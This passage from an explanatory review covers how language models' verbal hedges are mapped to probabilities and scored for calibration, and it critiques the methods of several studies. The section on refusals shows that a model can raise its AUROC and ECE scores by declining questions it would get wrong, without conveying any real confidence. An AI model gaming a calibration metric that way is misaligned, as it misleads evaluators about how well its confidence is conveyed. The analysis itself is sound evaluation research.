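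A newer model, GPT-5.4, did much better at describing how likely an event is. In the experiment with simulated forecasts described earlier, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its phrases followed the order of the underlying numbers. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78, GPT-4.1 mini 0.57 and a small DeepSeek R1 model 0.18. GPT-5.4 also gave the same phrase every time it saw the same forecast.

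Cerda-Mardini and colleagues penalize unused phrases by multiplying the score for order by log(k)/log(7), where k is how many of the seven available phrases a model used. A model that put everything in perfect order but used only three phrases would score 0.56. Because the penalty can be this large, they separately compared each choice with probability ranges from expert sources, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models. All the models tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one point on average.

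Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability a model is expressing, because models assign somewhat higher probabilities to hedges than people do. The warning holds only if models also use each hedge to express the probability they assign to it. But the models in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment chose phrases that were too strong, which would lead people to overestimate the probability.

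No model did well at describing how certain a forecast was. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.37, and the models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The low scores may be partly due to the task. For a forecast of around 55%, the standard deviation ranged from 1.6 points in the most certain case to about 7 in the least certain. There is no common standard for which of these counts as "highly uncertain", and the models saw one forecast at a time, so they couldn't compare them. The definition of certainty also affected the scores. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined certainty by the forecast's variance instead of the amount of data behind it.

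### Knowing a word and using it truthfully

In all these experiments, the probability came from the prompt or from the ordinary meaning of a word. When a model hedges its own answer, it must also estimate the probability that the answer is right. A model can interpret "very likely" as about 85% and still use it for answers that are right half the time.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) therefore defines a hedge's confidence by results instead of meaning:

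confidence of a hedge = correct answers containing it / all answers containing it

If a model writes "probably" in 40 answers and 22 are right, the value for "probably" is 55%, even if the model gives a different number when asked what the word means.

Duan and colleagues used a related approach with GPT-4o. They fitted a number to each expression so that the numbers best predicted which of its answers to science questions were correct, then compared them with human readings:

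| Expression | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

Duan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the words mean to GPT-4o and to people, but it is more likely that GPT-4o did not match its hedges to its chances of being right. The fitted values depend on how accurate GPT-4o was when it used each expression, not on how it interprets the expressions. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, the same model read hedges much as people do when the claims could not be checked.

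The exact values are doubtful. Duan and colleagues trained on only 300 questions from each dataset, and the 0% for "likely" probably reflects very few examples. "Confident", "positive" and "sure" all received exactly 83.9%, which also suggests that there was too little data to distinguish them. The table is more useful as an illustration of the difference between knowing a hedge and using it than as a measurement of that difference.

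### Hedges in a model's input

A hedge in the input can also change how strongly a model favours one fact over another. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, studied this without having the models write anything. For each fact, such as where the politician Balach Marri died, they wrote one sentence per possible answer: "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran" and so on. They computed the probability the model assigned to each sentence, rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

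Next they added "possibly" or "certainly" to every sentence, or began each one with "I'm x% confident that", with x between 0 and 100. If a hedge makes all the sentences less probable by the same factor, the confidence stays the same. It falls only if the hedge brings the sentences' probabilities closer together. For example, if the model assigns one of two sentences 7.4 times the probability of the other, its confidence in the more probable one is 88%. If adding "possibly" reduces the ratio to 2.7, that confidence falls to 73%.

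Most of the models were already overconfident, so lowering their confidence usually improved calibration. "Possibly" did this more consistently across models than numeric expressions of doubt such as "I'm 0% confident", which had smaller effects. Kissling and colleagues suggest that models learn less about numeric phrases because these phrases are rarer in training text.

But better calibration does not show that a model understood the hedge. In two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, "certainly" also reduced overconfidence, although its meaning suggests the opposite effect. Taken literally, "I'm 0% confident" implies that the statement is false, so a model that understood it might favour a wrong answer instead of becoming less sure of the right one. "Possibly" is a poor match for 0% because it leaves open whether the statement is true. The experiment also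 covered only models with up to 12 billion parameters and measured the probabilities of fixed sentences, so it cannot show whether words or numbers in a prompt would make a large chatbot's written answers better calibrated.

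## Turning a hedge into a score

To measure how well a model's hedges are calibrated, researchers need a word-to-number mapping, and the result depends on which one they choose. The earlier worked example of 100 answers shows how much. The model put 90% on 60 answers, of which 45 were right, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 were right. Suppose it writes "almost certainly" instead of 90% and "probably" instead of 60%, and readers take these words as 95% and 70%. Then

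ECE = 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.16

The numbers had an ECE of 0.09. AUROC stays at 0.58, because the same answers still carry the higher confidence. Other mappings produce other results from the same 100 answers:

| Value for "almost certainly" | Value for "probably" | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 60% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 69% | 69% | 0 | 0.50 |
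| 60% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Two studies can therefore report different calibration for identical answers, but their AUROC will be the same if their mappings rank the words in the same order.

### Classes and tables

Early work sorted answers into classes instead of giving them numbers. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used four classes: "don't know", low confidence, high confidence and other. Matching answers against templates worked poorly because people express doubt in many ways, so they trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, on 2,000 question–answer pairs labelled by hand. When it chose "high confidence", human annotators agreed 90% of the time, and it found 97% of the answers they had put in that class. But such a scheme counts both "probably" and "possibly" as low confidence,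 and computing ECE still requires assigning each class a probability.

A fixed table of human readings supplies the probabilities. Duan and colleagues prompted models to use hedges in their answers and to list them separately. A program then looked up each hedge in the table of 115 expressions and averaged the values:

linguistic confidence = (1/n) × Σᵢ (table value of hedge i)

They chose the average because earlier psychological research suggested that listeners combine several probability words this way. The method is transparent and takes little compute, and it always gives the same hedges the same score.

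The score also depends on where a phrase begins and ends. In the table, "I think it's" has a value of 63% and "think" has 49%, so the score can change by 14 points depending on which of the two the model lists. A program that searched for single words would make larger errors, such as scoring "not certain" (40%) as "certain" (96%). Phrases missing from the table have no value, and neither does a statement with no hedge.

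Averaging can also combine hedges that belong to different claims. Asked for the cause of a patient's stomach disease, DeepSeek-V3.1 was "fairly confident" of a diagnosis and said the disease was "most likely" due to an autoimmune reaction. The table values for these hedges are 76% and 85%, so the answer, which was wrong, scores about 81%.

With the human table, AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations that Duan and colleagues tested. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where AUROC was 0.41, meaning that answers that sounded more certain were more often wrong.

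### A language model as judge

A model that reads the whole answer can score phrases that no table lists. Yona and colleagues gave Gemini Ultra, a Google model, each question and answer with a few scored examples. The model extracted the claim and scored its decisiveness from 0 to 1. To check the scores, they rewrote 100 answers to include known hedges. The average score for each hedge generally agreed with the University of Illinois survey.

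The scored examples in the prompt influence the result. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the prompt in which an answer with "I think" scores 0.8. Duan and colleagues' table lists "I think it's" at 63%. Switching from the table to this judge could therefore make a model look about 17 points more confident whenever it writes "I think".

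A judge may also know whether the claim is true. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues described earlier, models gave the same hedge a lower number when it was attached to a false statement. This would make hedges look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they are. Suppose a judge recognizes every error among the 100 answers and takes five points off it. The wrong answers with "almost certainly" drop from 95% to 90% and those with "probably" from 70% to 65%. Every tie between a right and a wrong answer now goes to the right one, and AUROC rises from 0.58 to

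(720 + 1,059) / 2,139 = 0.83

The words haven't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the judge's knowledge. The distortion would be smaller in practice, because judges don't recognize every error and their scores vary for other reasons. Researchers could prevent most of it by replacing the claim with a placeholder before the judge sees the sentence.

### A mapper trained on human ratings

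Tao and colleagues trained a small model to do the same job. They first gave 200 factual questions, with the correct answers, to four large models, including GPT-5. Each model wrote ten sentences per question at each of five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. The researchers then drew 10,000 of these 40,000 sentences at random and had five online workers rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100.

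They then used this data to train a mapper, which consists of DistilRoBERTa, a compact language model, and one extra layer that outputs a score. They measured its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its scores and the average human ratings. The square root of this figure gives a typical error in points:

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error | Time for one evaluation |
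|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt | 278.4 | 16.7 points | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5 asked directly for a score | 183.2 | 13.5 points | 678 seconds |
| Mapper trained on the five intended levels | 85.2 | 9.2 points | 1.3 seconds |
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7.1 points | 1.3 seconds |

The mapper costs almost nothing to run, whereas the decisiveness prompt cost about $3 per evaluation. The mapper's low cost makes it practical to score hedges across many models and datasets, as Tao and colleagues later did when they compared hedges with written numbers.

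Its low error is less impressive than it looks, because Tao and colleagues removed most of the disagreement between raters before the test. They identified workers who reliably gave refusals a score of 0, as instructed, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings at each of the five levels. From all 50,000 ratings, they kept only those within one standard deviation of the mean for the sentence's level. That left 12,762, or 26%. If all the workers had rated like the reliable ones and the ratings had followed a bell curve, they would have kept about 68%.

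Finally, they kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings. This left 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences for the test set, 988 of them from the "moderate" level and only 64 from the "high" level. The filter presumably removed many careless ratings, but it also removed ratings from careful raters who read a phrase in an unusual way. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable scores for "I believe the answer is apple". A typical error of seven points shows that the mapper predicts the average of the remaining ratings, but gives little indication of how closely it would match any one reader.

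The comparison with GPT-5 also favours the mapper. The workers' instructions included sample scores, such as 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "it might have been". The mapper could learn this scale from its training data, which came from the same workers and survey, but GPT-5's direct prompt contained no examples. The decisiveness prompt puts GPT-5 at a different disadvantage, because it assigns refusals a score of 1, equivalent to 100 on the workers' scale, while the workers were supposed to rate them 0. The test set contains only 11 refusals, but if GPT-5 scored them all as 100 and the workers scored them all as 0, they would add 68 points to GPT-5's mean squared error. A fairer test would give GPT-5 the workers' instructions, or try the mapper on ratings from a different survey.

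### Refitting the values to a model's errors

Tables, judges and mappers all try to reproduce how people read a hedge. Duan and colleagues took the opposite approach with VOCAL, the method behind the fitted values for GPT-4o described earlier. Each hedge i starts with an adjustable value cᵢ, and an answer's confidence c is again the average over its hedges. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the method adjusts the values to minimize the cross-entropy

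loss = −z × log(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − c)

averaged over the training answers. The loss is large when a confident answer is wrong or a doubtful one is right. If every answer contains exactly one hedge, the best value for a hedge is simply the share of its answers that are right. In the 100-answer example, that gives 75% and 60%, which removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged. Refitting can raise AUROC only if it changes the order of the answers' scores or breaks ties between them.

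Rare hedges are a problem, since a phrase that occurs once, in a correct answer, fits best at 100%. VOCAL therefore adds a smoothing penalty for giving similar phrases different values:

penalty = γ × Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ × (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Here Wᵢⱼ is the similarity of phrases i and j, and γ sets how strong the smoothing is. Duan and colleagues call the similarity semantic but measure it by the three-part fragments that the phrases share. Because the phrases are so short, the fragments are probably sequences of three letters. If so, "likely" counts as very similar to "unlikely" and not at all similar to "probable", and the smoothing would pull opposites together but not synonyms.

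Smoothing was also too weak to prevent strange results. For GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, the fitted value was 99.7% for "likely" and 0.8% for "highly likely". The same list includes "best course of action" at 100% and "important" at 0%, though neither is a hedge. VOCAL can use any phrase that happens to appear with right or wrong answers in the training data, so its values don't necessarily reflect confidence.

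The values still predicted errors better than the human table did across the models and datasets that Duan and colleagues tested. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on school maths, where AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. Reversing every score in the human table would have produced almost the same result, since that changes an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.59.

Duan and colleagues also compared VOCAL with two methods that use the token probabilities of a single answer. VOCAL had the highest AUROC in five of six comparisons, with values between 0.57 and 0.72. On hard maths problems answered by DeepSeek-V3.1, it reached 0.72, against 0.57 for the better of the other two. But the researchers asked the models to hedge only when testing VOCAL, so the methods scored different sets of answers. VOCAL did about as well as methods that sample five answers, though several of these did better on TriviaQA.

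VOCAL's AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.60 as the number of training answers grew from 100 to 500. Values fitted to one model's answers to science questions also worked reasonably well for other models (AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72), so part of what VOCAL learns is common to several models. A fitted table stays useful only while the model keeps using each hedge in the same way, including on new tasks.

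### Hedges as distributions

A single value for each hedge hides the disagreement between readers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase by a Beta distribution instead, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 50% and falls away on both sides. Given the mean m and variance v of people's readings in a survey, one can calculate the parameters from

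α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1

If readings of "likely" have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, then α + β = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, so α is 14 and β is 6.

Wang and colleagues also adapt ECE to these curves. An answer no longer falls into one confidence bin but counts partly in each, in proportion to the share of its curve that lies there. In the earlier example, 70% of the answers with "likely" are right, and Dana reads the word as 55% while Lee reads it as 85%. Scored at their average reading, the model has an ECE of 0. If half of each answer counts at 55% and half at 85%, then

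ECE = 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.85 − 0.70| = 0.15

This equals each reader's error. The model cannot remove this error by using "likely" for a different set of answers. It needs a phrase that people read more consistently.

Beta curves suit words whose readings cluster around one value, but not words that readers interpret in two distinct ways. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 71% of people read "possible" as 50% and the rest read it as 5%. The fitted curve would peak at about 27%, although nobody in the example reads the word that way.

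Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, apply the idea to whole answers, so that they can score several hedges in context. Three small language models each rate an answer's confidence three times, and the nine ratings determine a Beta curve. The average ratings matched human ones well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But the human ratings were the filtered ones from Tao and colleagues, which had already lost most of their disagreement, and the models' prompt included human scores from the same source. The comparison therefore supports the centre of each curve but not its width, which is meant to show how much human readers disagree. The width is actually based on how much nine ratings from three models differ, and Belem and colleagues found that models vary much less than a crowd of people.

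The width matters because Yeh and colleagues use it in a new score, Faithfulness Divergence. Despite its name, the score compares an answer's confidence with whether the answer was right, not with the model's own certainty. It starts from the answer's curve, updates the curve after the truth comes out (y = 1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), and measures the change:

FD = (α + β) × KL( Beta(α + y, β + 1 − y) ‖ Beta(α, β) )

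KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In one test, wrong answers that sounded confident to all raters had an average score of 2.93. Wrong answers on which the raters disagreed scored 0.49, but these also sounded somewhat less confident on average (66% against 81%).

The score treats agreement between readers as if it were the strength of one reader's belief. Dana and Lee disagree about what "likely" means, but each may be quite sure of their own interpretation. A wrong answer will surprise Lee just as much whether or not Dana shares his. For a given average confidence, a model could lower its penalty on wrong answers by choosing words that people interpret inconsistently. Yeh and colleagues advise against using the score as a training target and recommend reading it alongside calibration.

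### Whose table to use

A table fitted to a model usually predicts that model's errors better than one based on how people interpret hedges, but users don't have the fitted table. A program using the values fitted to GPT-4o would flag a "very likely" answer as doubtful, while a user would probably trust it.

The right table therefore depends on who acts on the score. If a program uses the score to decide which answers to send to a human checker, the ordinary meaning of the words is irrelevant, and a fitted table is better. If the aim is to find out whether a model's hedges inform or mislead its users, the scores have to come from how people interpret the words. Fitting can remove the calibration error from almost any consistent set of words, so a low ECE from a fitted table is no evidence that users are well informed. Even a model that wrote "unlikely" on its best answers and "certain" on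 its worst could get a low ECE this way.

Even the choice between two lists of ordinary readings affects the result. Wang and colleagues let models choose from a fixed set of phrases, and calibration was better when GPT-4o had proposed the phrases and their probability distributions than when both came from a survey of people. They conclude that relying on a model's own perception of the phrases is more effective. That may be true for predicting errors, but a user's reading is closer to the survey than to GPT-4o's distributions, so the survey is the better guide to what users learn from the answers.

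One way to make the two tables agree is to keep the human readings fixed and change the words. Wang and colleagues do this with a calibration map, which specifies how often to replace one phrase with another, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". They choose the replacements that reduce ECE the most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. They first tested the method on radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports and treating the more detailed CT scan as the truth. The radiologists were overconfident about edema, a build-up of fluid, and the map replaces some of their uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

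For language models, the map reduced ECE on questions about common misconceptions from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On science questions, where both models were already well calibrated, ECE rose by 0.01. Wang and colleagues calculated these figures using the values GPT-4o proposed for the phrases, so they show that the method works but not that human readers would see the same improvement.

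Changing words can also destroy information. In the 100-answer example, replacing every "almost certainly" with "probably" would reduce ECE from 0.16 to 0.01, because 69% of all the answers are right and readers take "probably" as 70%. But every answer would then carry the same hedge, so AUROC would fall to 0.5. It would be better to replace "almost certainly" with "good chance" (72.4% in Duan and colleagues' table) and "probably" with "reasonable chance" (61.5%). ECE would then be 0.02, and AUROC would stay at 0.58.

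Yeh and colleagues rewrite the whole answer instead of swapping single phrases. They adjust each answer's average confidence to fit the model's past accuracy, look up five hedges with similar curves, and have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges as a guide. On three question sets, this lowered the distributional version of ECE by 38% to 43% when the confidence estimate came from the original wording, and by 45% to 59% when it came from agreement among 20 sampled answers. Such agreement can reveal doubt that the original wording leaves out.

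These gains depend on how three small models read hedges, because the same models rated both the hedges that guided the rewriting and the rewritten answers. If the models read a phrase differently from people, the rewriting would adapt the answers to the models' reading and the score would still improve. Yeh and colleagues did not ask people to rate the rewritten answers, so the size of the benefit for human readers is unknown.

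## Whether hedges predict correct answers as well as numbers do

Once hedges have scores, researchers can test whether they predict correct answers as well as written numbers do. Hedges were the better predictor in the largest experiment, but numbers were better in the most recent one. In a third experiment, the result for a single model changed with the set of questions.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence as either a percentage or a word from an ordered scale. According to Ulmer and colleagues, experimenters using this kind of training first estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then train the model to write that estimate as a number or a phrase. Both forms express the same estimate, except that a short scale of words rounds it more coarsely. Such an experiment is weak evidence about the hedges a model chooses without this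 training.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues used prompting alone to compare the two forms, asking for a probability in some prompts and a likelihood phrase in others. They converted the phrases to numbers using either values from human readers or values fitted to a small set of graded answers. The fitted values improve the phrases' calibration, so the comparison is uneven unless the experimenter also refits the written numbers.

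Later comparisons are scarce because few researchers study hedges in natural sentences. Only 19% of the 53 publications that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed dealt with such hedges.

### Eighty models on multiple-choice questions

In May 2025, Tao and colleagues compared hedges, written numbers and token probabilities in 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. In a single prompt, they told each model to give a short step-by-step explanation, hedge if it was uncertain, and provide the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. A program removed the number from each reply, and another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored how certain the rest sounded.

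Averaged over all the models, hedges did about 10% better than the second-best method in both ECE and AUROC. Tao and colleagues concluded that hedges "consistently" outperform the other two methods. Their results for individual models do not support that word:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, hedges | ECE, numbers | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.298 | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.513 |
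| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.356 | 0.663 | 0.763 | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 0.341 | 0.677 | 0.760 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.334 | 0.361 | 0.755 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.194 | 0.208 | 0.728 | 0.706 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.774 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 78.4% | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 84.6% | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.741 | 0.776 |
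| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 88.0% | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.762 | 0.778 |

Hedges' lead comes largely from weak models. In 17 models that answered fewer than 45% of the questions correctly, hedges were ahead by an average of 0.19 in AUROC and 0.21 in ECE. In 18 models that answered more than 75% correctly, the average difference was below 0.01 on both measures. Numbers had the higher AUROC in ten of those 18 models, hedges had it in seven, and the two tied in GPT-4.1. Hedges had the lower ECE in 14, but never by much more than 0.02, while in DeepSeek-chat the ECE was 0.054 lower for numbers.

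Tao and colleagues give one reason small models do so well. These models often ignored parts of the prompt or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to give such replies low scores. Many of these replies were also wrong, so a low score predicted an error even when the model had not hedged.

Gemma 3 1B is probably an example. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the judge's scores for its replies averaged at most 47%. If the model was overconfident throughout, the numeric confidence it stated in the same replies averaged about 96%, so it is unlikely to have hedged heavily in the text just before those numbers.

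The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have detected wrong answers. It was given the question along with the explanation, and it answered 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when tested on them, far more than Gemma 3 1B and somewhat fewer than DeepSeek-reasoner. If it gave lower confidence scores to answers it detected as wrong, hedges would have seemed to predict correct answers better than they did, much more so for weak models than for strong ones, which fits the results.

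Tao and colleagues told the judge to consider only the reply. They checked its reading of hedges with sentences such as "Laura believes it is likely that their boss owns a blue car." The judge could not know whether such claims were true, so the check could not have revealed this problem.

A comparison with repeated sampling adds to the doubt. For the Qwen3 family, Tao and colleagues also asked each question ten more times and counted how many of the new answers agreed with the original:

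| Model | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.723 | 0.704 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.817 |

Agreement and written numbers were mostly more informative in larger models, as one would expect if larger models are better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. Hedge scores showed the opposite trend. In the smallest model, the hedge score for one reply was more informative about errors than ten further answers were, but the extra information more likely came from the judge than from the hedges. In the 32B model, agreement was also much better calibrated than either form of stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.22 for hedges and 0.23 for numbers.

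The prompt told the model to hedge its answer but allowed only a letter in the answer field and no words outside the format. Hedges could therefore appear only in the explanation, where "probably" may refer to one step of the reasoning rather than to the answer. The number came last, so the hedges could have influenced it. Using one reply for both forms keeps accuracy identical, but the two signals are not independent.

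Missing replies could also distort the results. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of replies because their program could not extract an answer or a confidence score. For Qwen3-0.6B, they excluded up to 5,000 replies, about 42% of the questions. The weakest models' scores therefore cover only the replies that followed the format well enough for the program to read.

The subject of a question affected all the methods. AUROC was over 10% higher in maths, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Tao and colleagues also ranked the models by ECE and by AUROC. Hedges and numbers gave similar rankings by ECE, but their rankings by AUROC agreed much less. Accuracy probably explains part of the agreement on ECE, because a model that sounds sure of nearly everything has a low ECE if it is usually right.

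### Short factual questions

Tao and colleagues revisited the comparison in September 2025 with a different design. They asked short factual questions using three prompts. The first asked only for an answer of at most one sentence. The second added an instruction to hedge if the model was uncertain. The third asked for the answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in a fixed format.

The trained mapper, the small model described earlier, scored the hedges. This design avoids two problems of the May experiment because the hedge is in the same sentence as the answer and the mapper is probably too small to recognize many wrong answers.

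SimpleQA was the hardest of the three question sets. GPT-5 mini answered only about 20% of it correctly. The results for ten models were:

| Model | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, numbers | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 | 0.196 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.342 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.694 | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.326 | 0.356 |
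| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.640 | 0.434 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.527 | 0.193 | 0.458 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.708 | 0.542 | 0.687 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.638 | 0.502 | 0.807 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.431 | 0.680 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.474 | 0.562 | 0.734 | 0.630 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 | 0.467 | 0.431 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.406 | 0.548 |

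Under the plain prompt, the wording of seven models' answers predicted whether they were correct only slightly better than chance, or no better. This would be expected if the models seldom hedged. The instruction to hedge raised AUROC for every model, by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.02 for GPT-5.

With that instruction, hedges had the higher AUROC in four models and numbers in five, while the two were nearly tied in GPT-5 mini. Tao and colleagues report that instructed hedges outperformed numbers on average, but the average AUROCs are almost equal, so the claim depends mainly on ECE.

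They also describe instructed hedges as comparable to semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers. This slightly overstates how well the hedges did. Across the eight models with both results, the average AUROC was 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for instructed hedges.

Reasoning can make hedges more informative, as it does with numbers. When Tao and colleagues let GPT-5 reason for about 1,000 tokens, its hedges became more informative under both the plain prompt and the instruction to hedge. Most of the other models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the table may underestimate how informative their hedges can be.

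### Refusals and the two scores

Tao and colleagues counted an abstention as an answer with zero confidence when they computed AUROC but excluded it from ECE, so a model can improve both scores by refusing to answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 right and sounds 80% confident every time. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE is 0.40. Now suppose it replies "I don't know" to 30 of the 60 questions that it would have got wrong and changes nothing else. If those replies count as incorrect, each of them ranks below every correct answer, while the other 30 errors still tie with the correct answers:

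AUROC = (40 × 30 × 1 + 40 × 30 × ½) / (40 × 60) = 0.75

ECE now covers 70 answers, of which 57% are right, so it falls to 0.23. Both scores are much better, even though the model has hedged none of its answers.

An instruction to hedge can also produce refusals, as it did in Yona and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's improvement may therefore come from refusing, and the AUROC alone cannot show how much. The grading rules make refusals even harder to separate from hedged answers. If the correct figure is "120k", "around 100k" counts as not attempted, although a reader would see it as an approximate answer.

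Under the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini's AUROC was 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.54 on NQ-Open, an easier set where it answered nearly 60% of questions correctly. The most likely explanation is that it refused many of the hard questions on SimpleQA. If so, the tie between hedges and numbers on SimpleQA partly reflects its refusals in both formats.

### Better ranking, worse calibration

For three of the models, Tao and colleagues reported results on NQ-Open and on another set of factual questions, PopQA:

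| Model and questions | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, numbers | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.602 | 0.739 | 0.254 | 0.211 | 0.322 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.665 | 0.791 | 0.292 | 0.231 | 0.327 |
| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.711 | 0.269 | 0.236 | 0.312 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.715 | 0.739 | 0.273 | 0.250 | 0.306 |
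| Qwen3-235B, NQ-Open | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.298 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-235B, PopQA | 0.708 | 0.656 | 0.326 | 0.208 | 0.497 |

Numbers ranked the answers better in five of the six rows, but instructed hedges had a lower ECE in all six. Answers to the plain prompt also had a lower ECE than the written numbers in every row, although in some rows their wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

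The mapper's scale could explain this. In Tao and colleagues' rating data, the sentence "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" contains no hedge, yet its five ratings average 78. Suppose the mapper learned to score flat statements at about 78%, and a model is right half the time. The model's ECE is 0.28 if it always makes flat statements and 0.45 if it always writes "95%". Readers can't tell which answers to doubt in either case, so the lower ECE reflects only the lower score the mapper gives flat statements.

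Hedges can still improve calibration beyond this effect. In all six rows, ECE was lower when the models were told to hedge than under the plain prompt, and the same mapper scored both. But not all of the gap between hedges and numbers is evidence that hedges convey confidence better.

### Training a model to hedge

Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being told to. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and sorted the results into five levels of confidence. They then had larger models write sentences to match each level, and trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs of questions and sentences.

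| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | NQ-Open, ECE | NQ-Open, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, before training | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Told to hedge, before training | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Written number, before training | 0.807 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.569 |
| Plain prompt, after training | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

The trained model's hedges were far more informative than the original model's numbers on NQ-Open, but numbers still had the higher AUROC on SimpleQA. The hedges improved more on the dataset that wasn't used for training questions, so some of what the model learned generalized beyond the training dataset.

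The comparison favours hedges, however, because the model was trained to express confidence in hedges but not in numbers. Tao and colleagues could have taught it to write the same estimates as percentages, as Lin and colleagues had done in 2022. The experiment shows that training can make default hedges useful, but it cannot show that words express the estimates better than percentages.

### When the model chooses the form

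Ulmer and colleagues let the model decide. In their role-plays with 250 trivia questions, the prompt told each model to state its confidence as a percentage, to use hedges or other markers, or to do neither. They scored the numbers by ECE and the words by Yule's Y, which measures whether strengtheners accompany right answers and weakeners accompany wrong ones:

Y = (√(a × d) − √(b × c)) / (√(a × d) + √(b × c))

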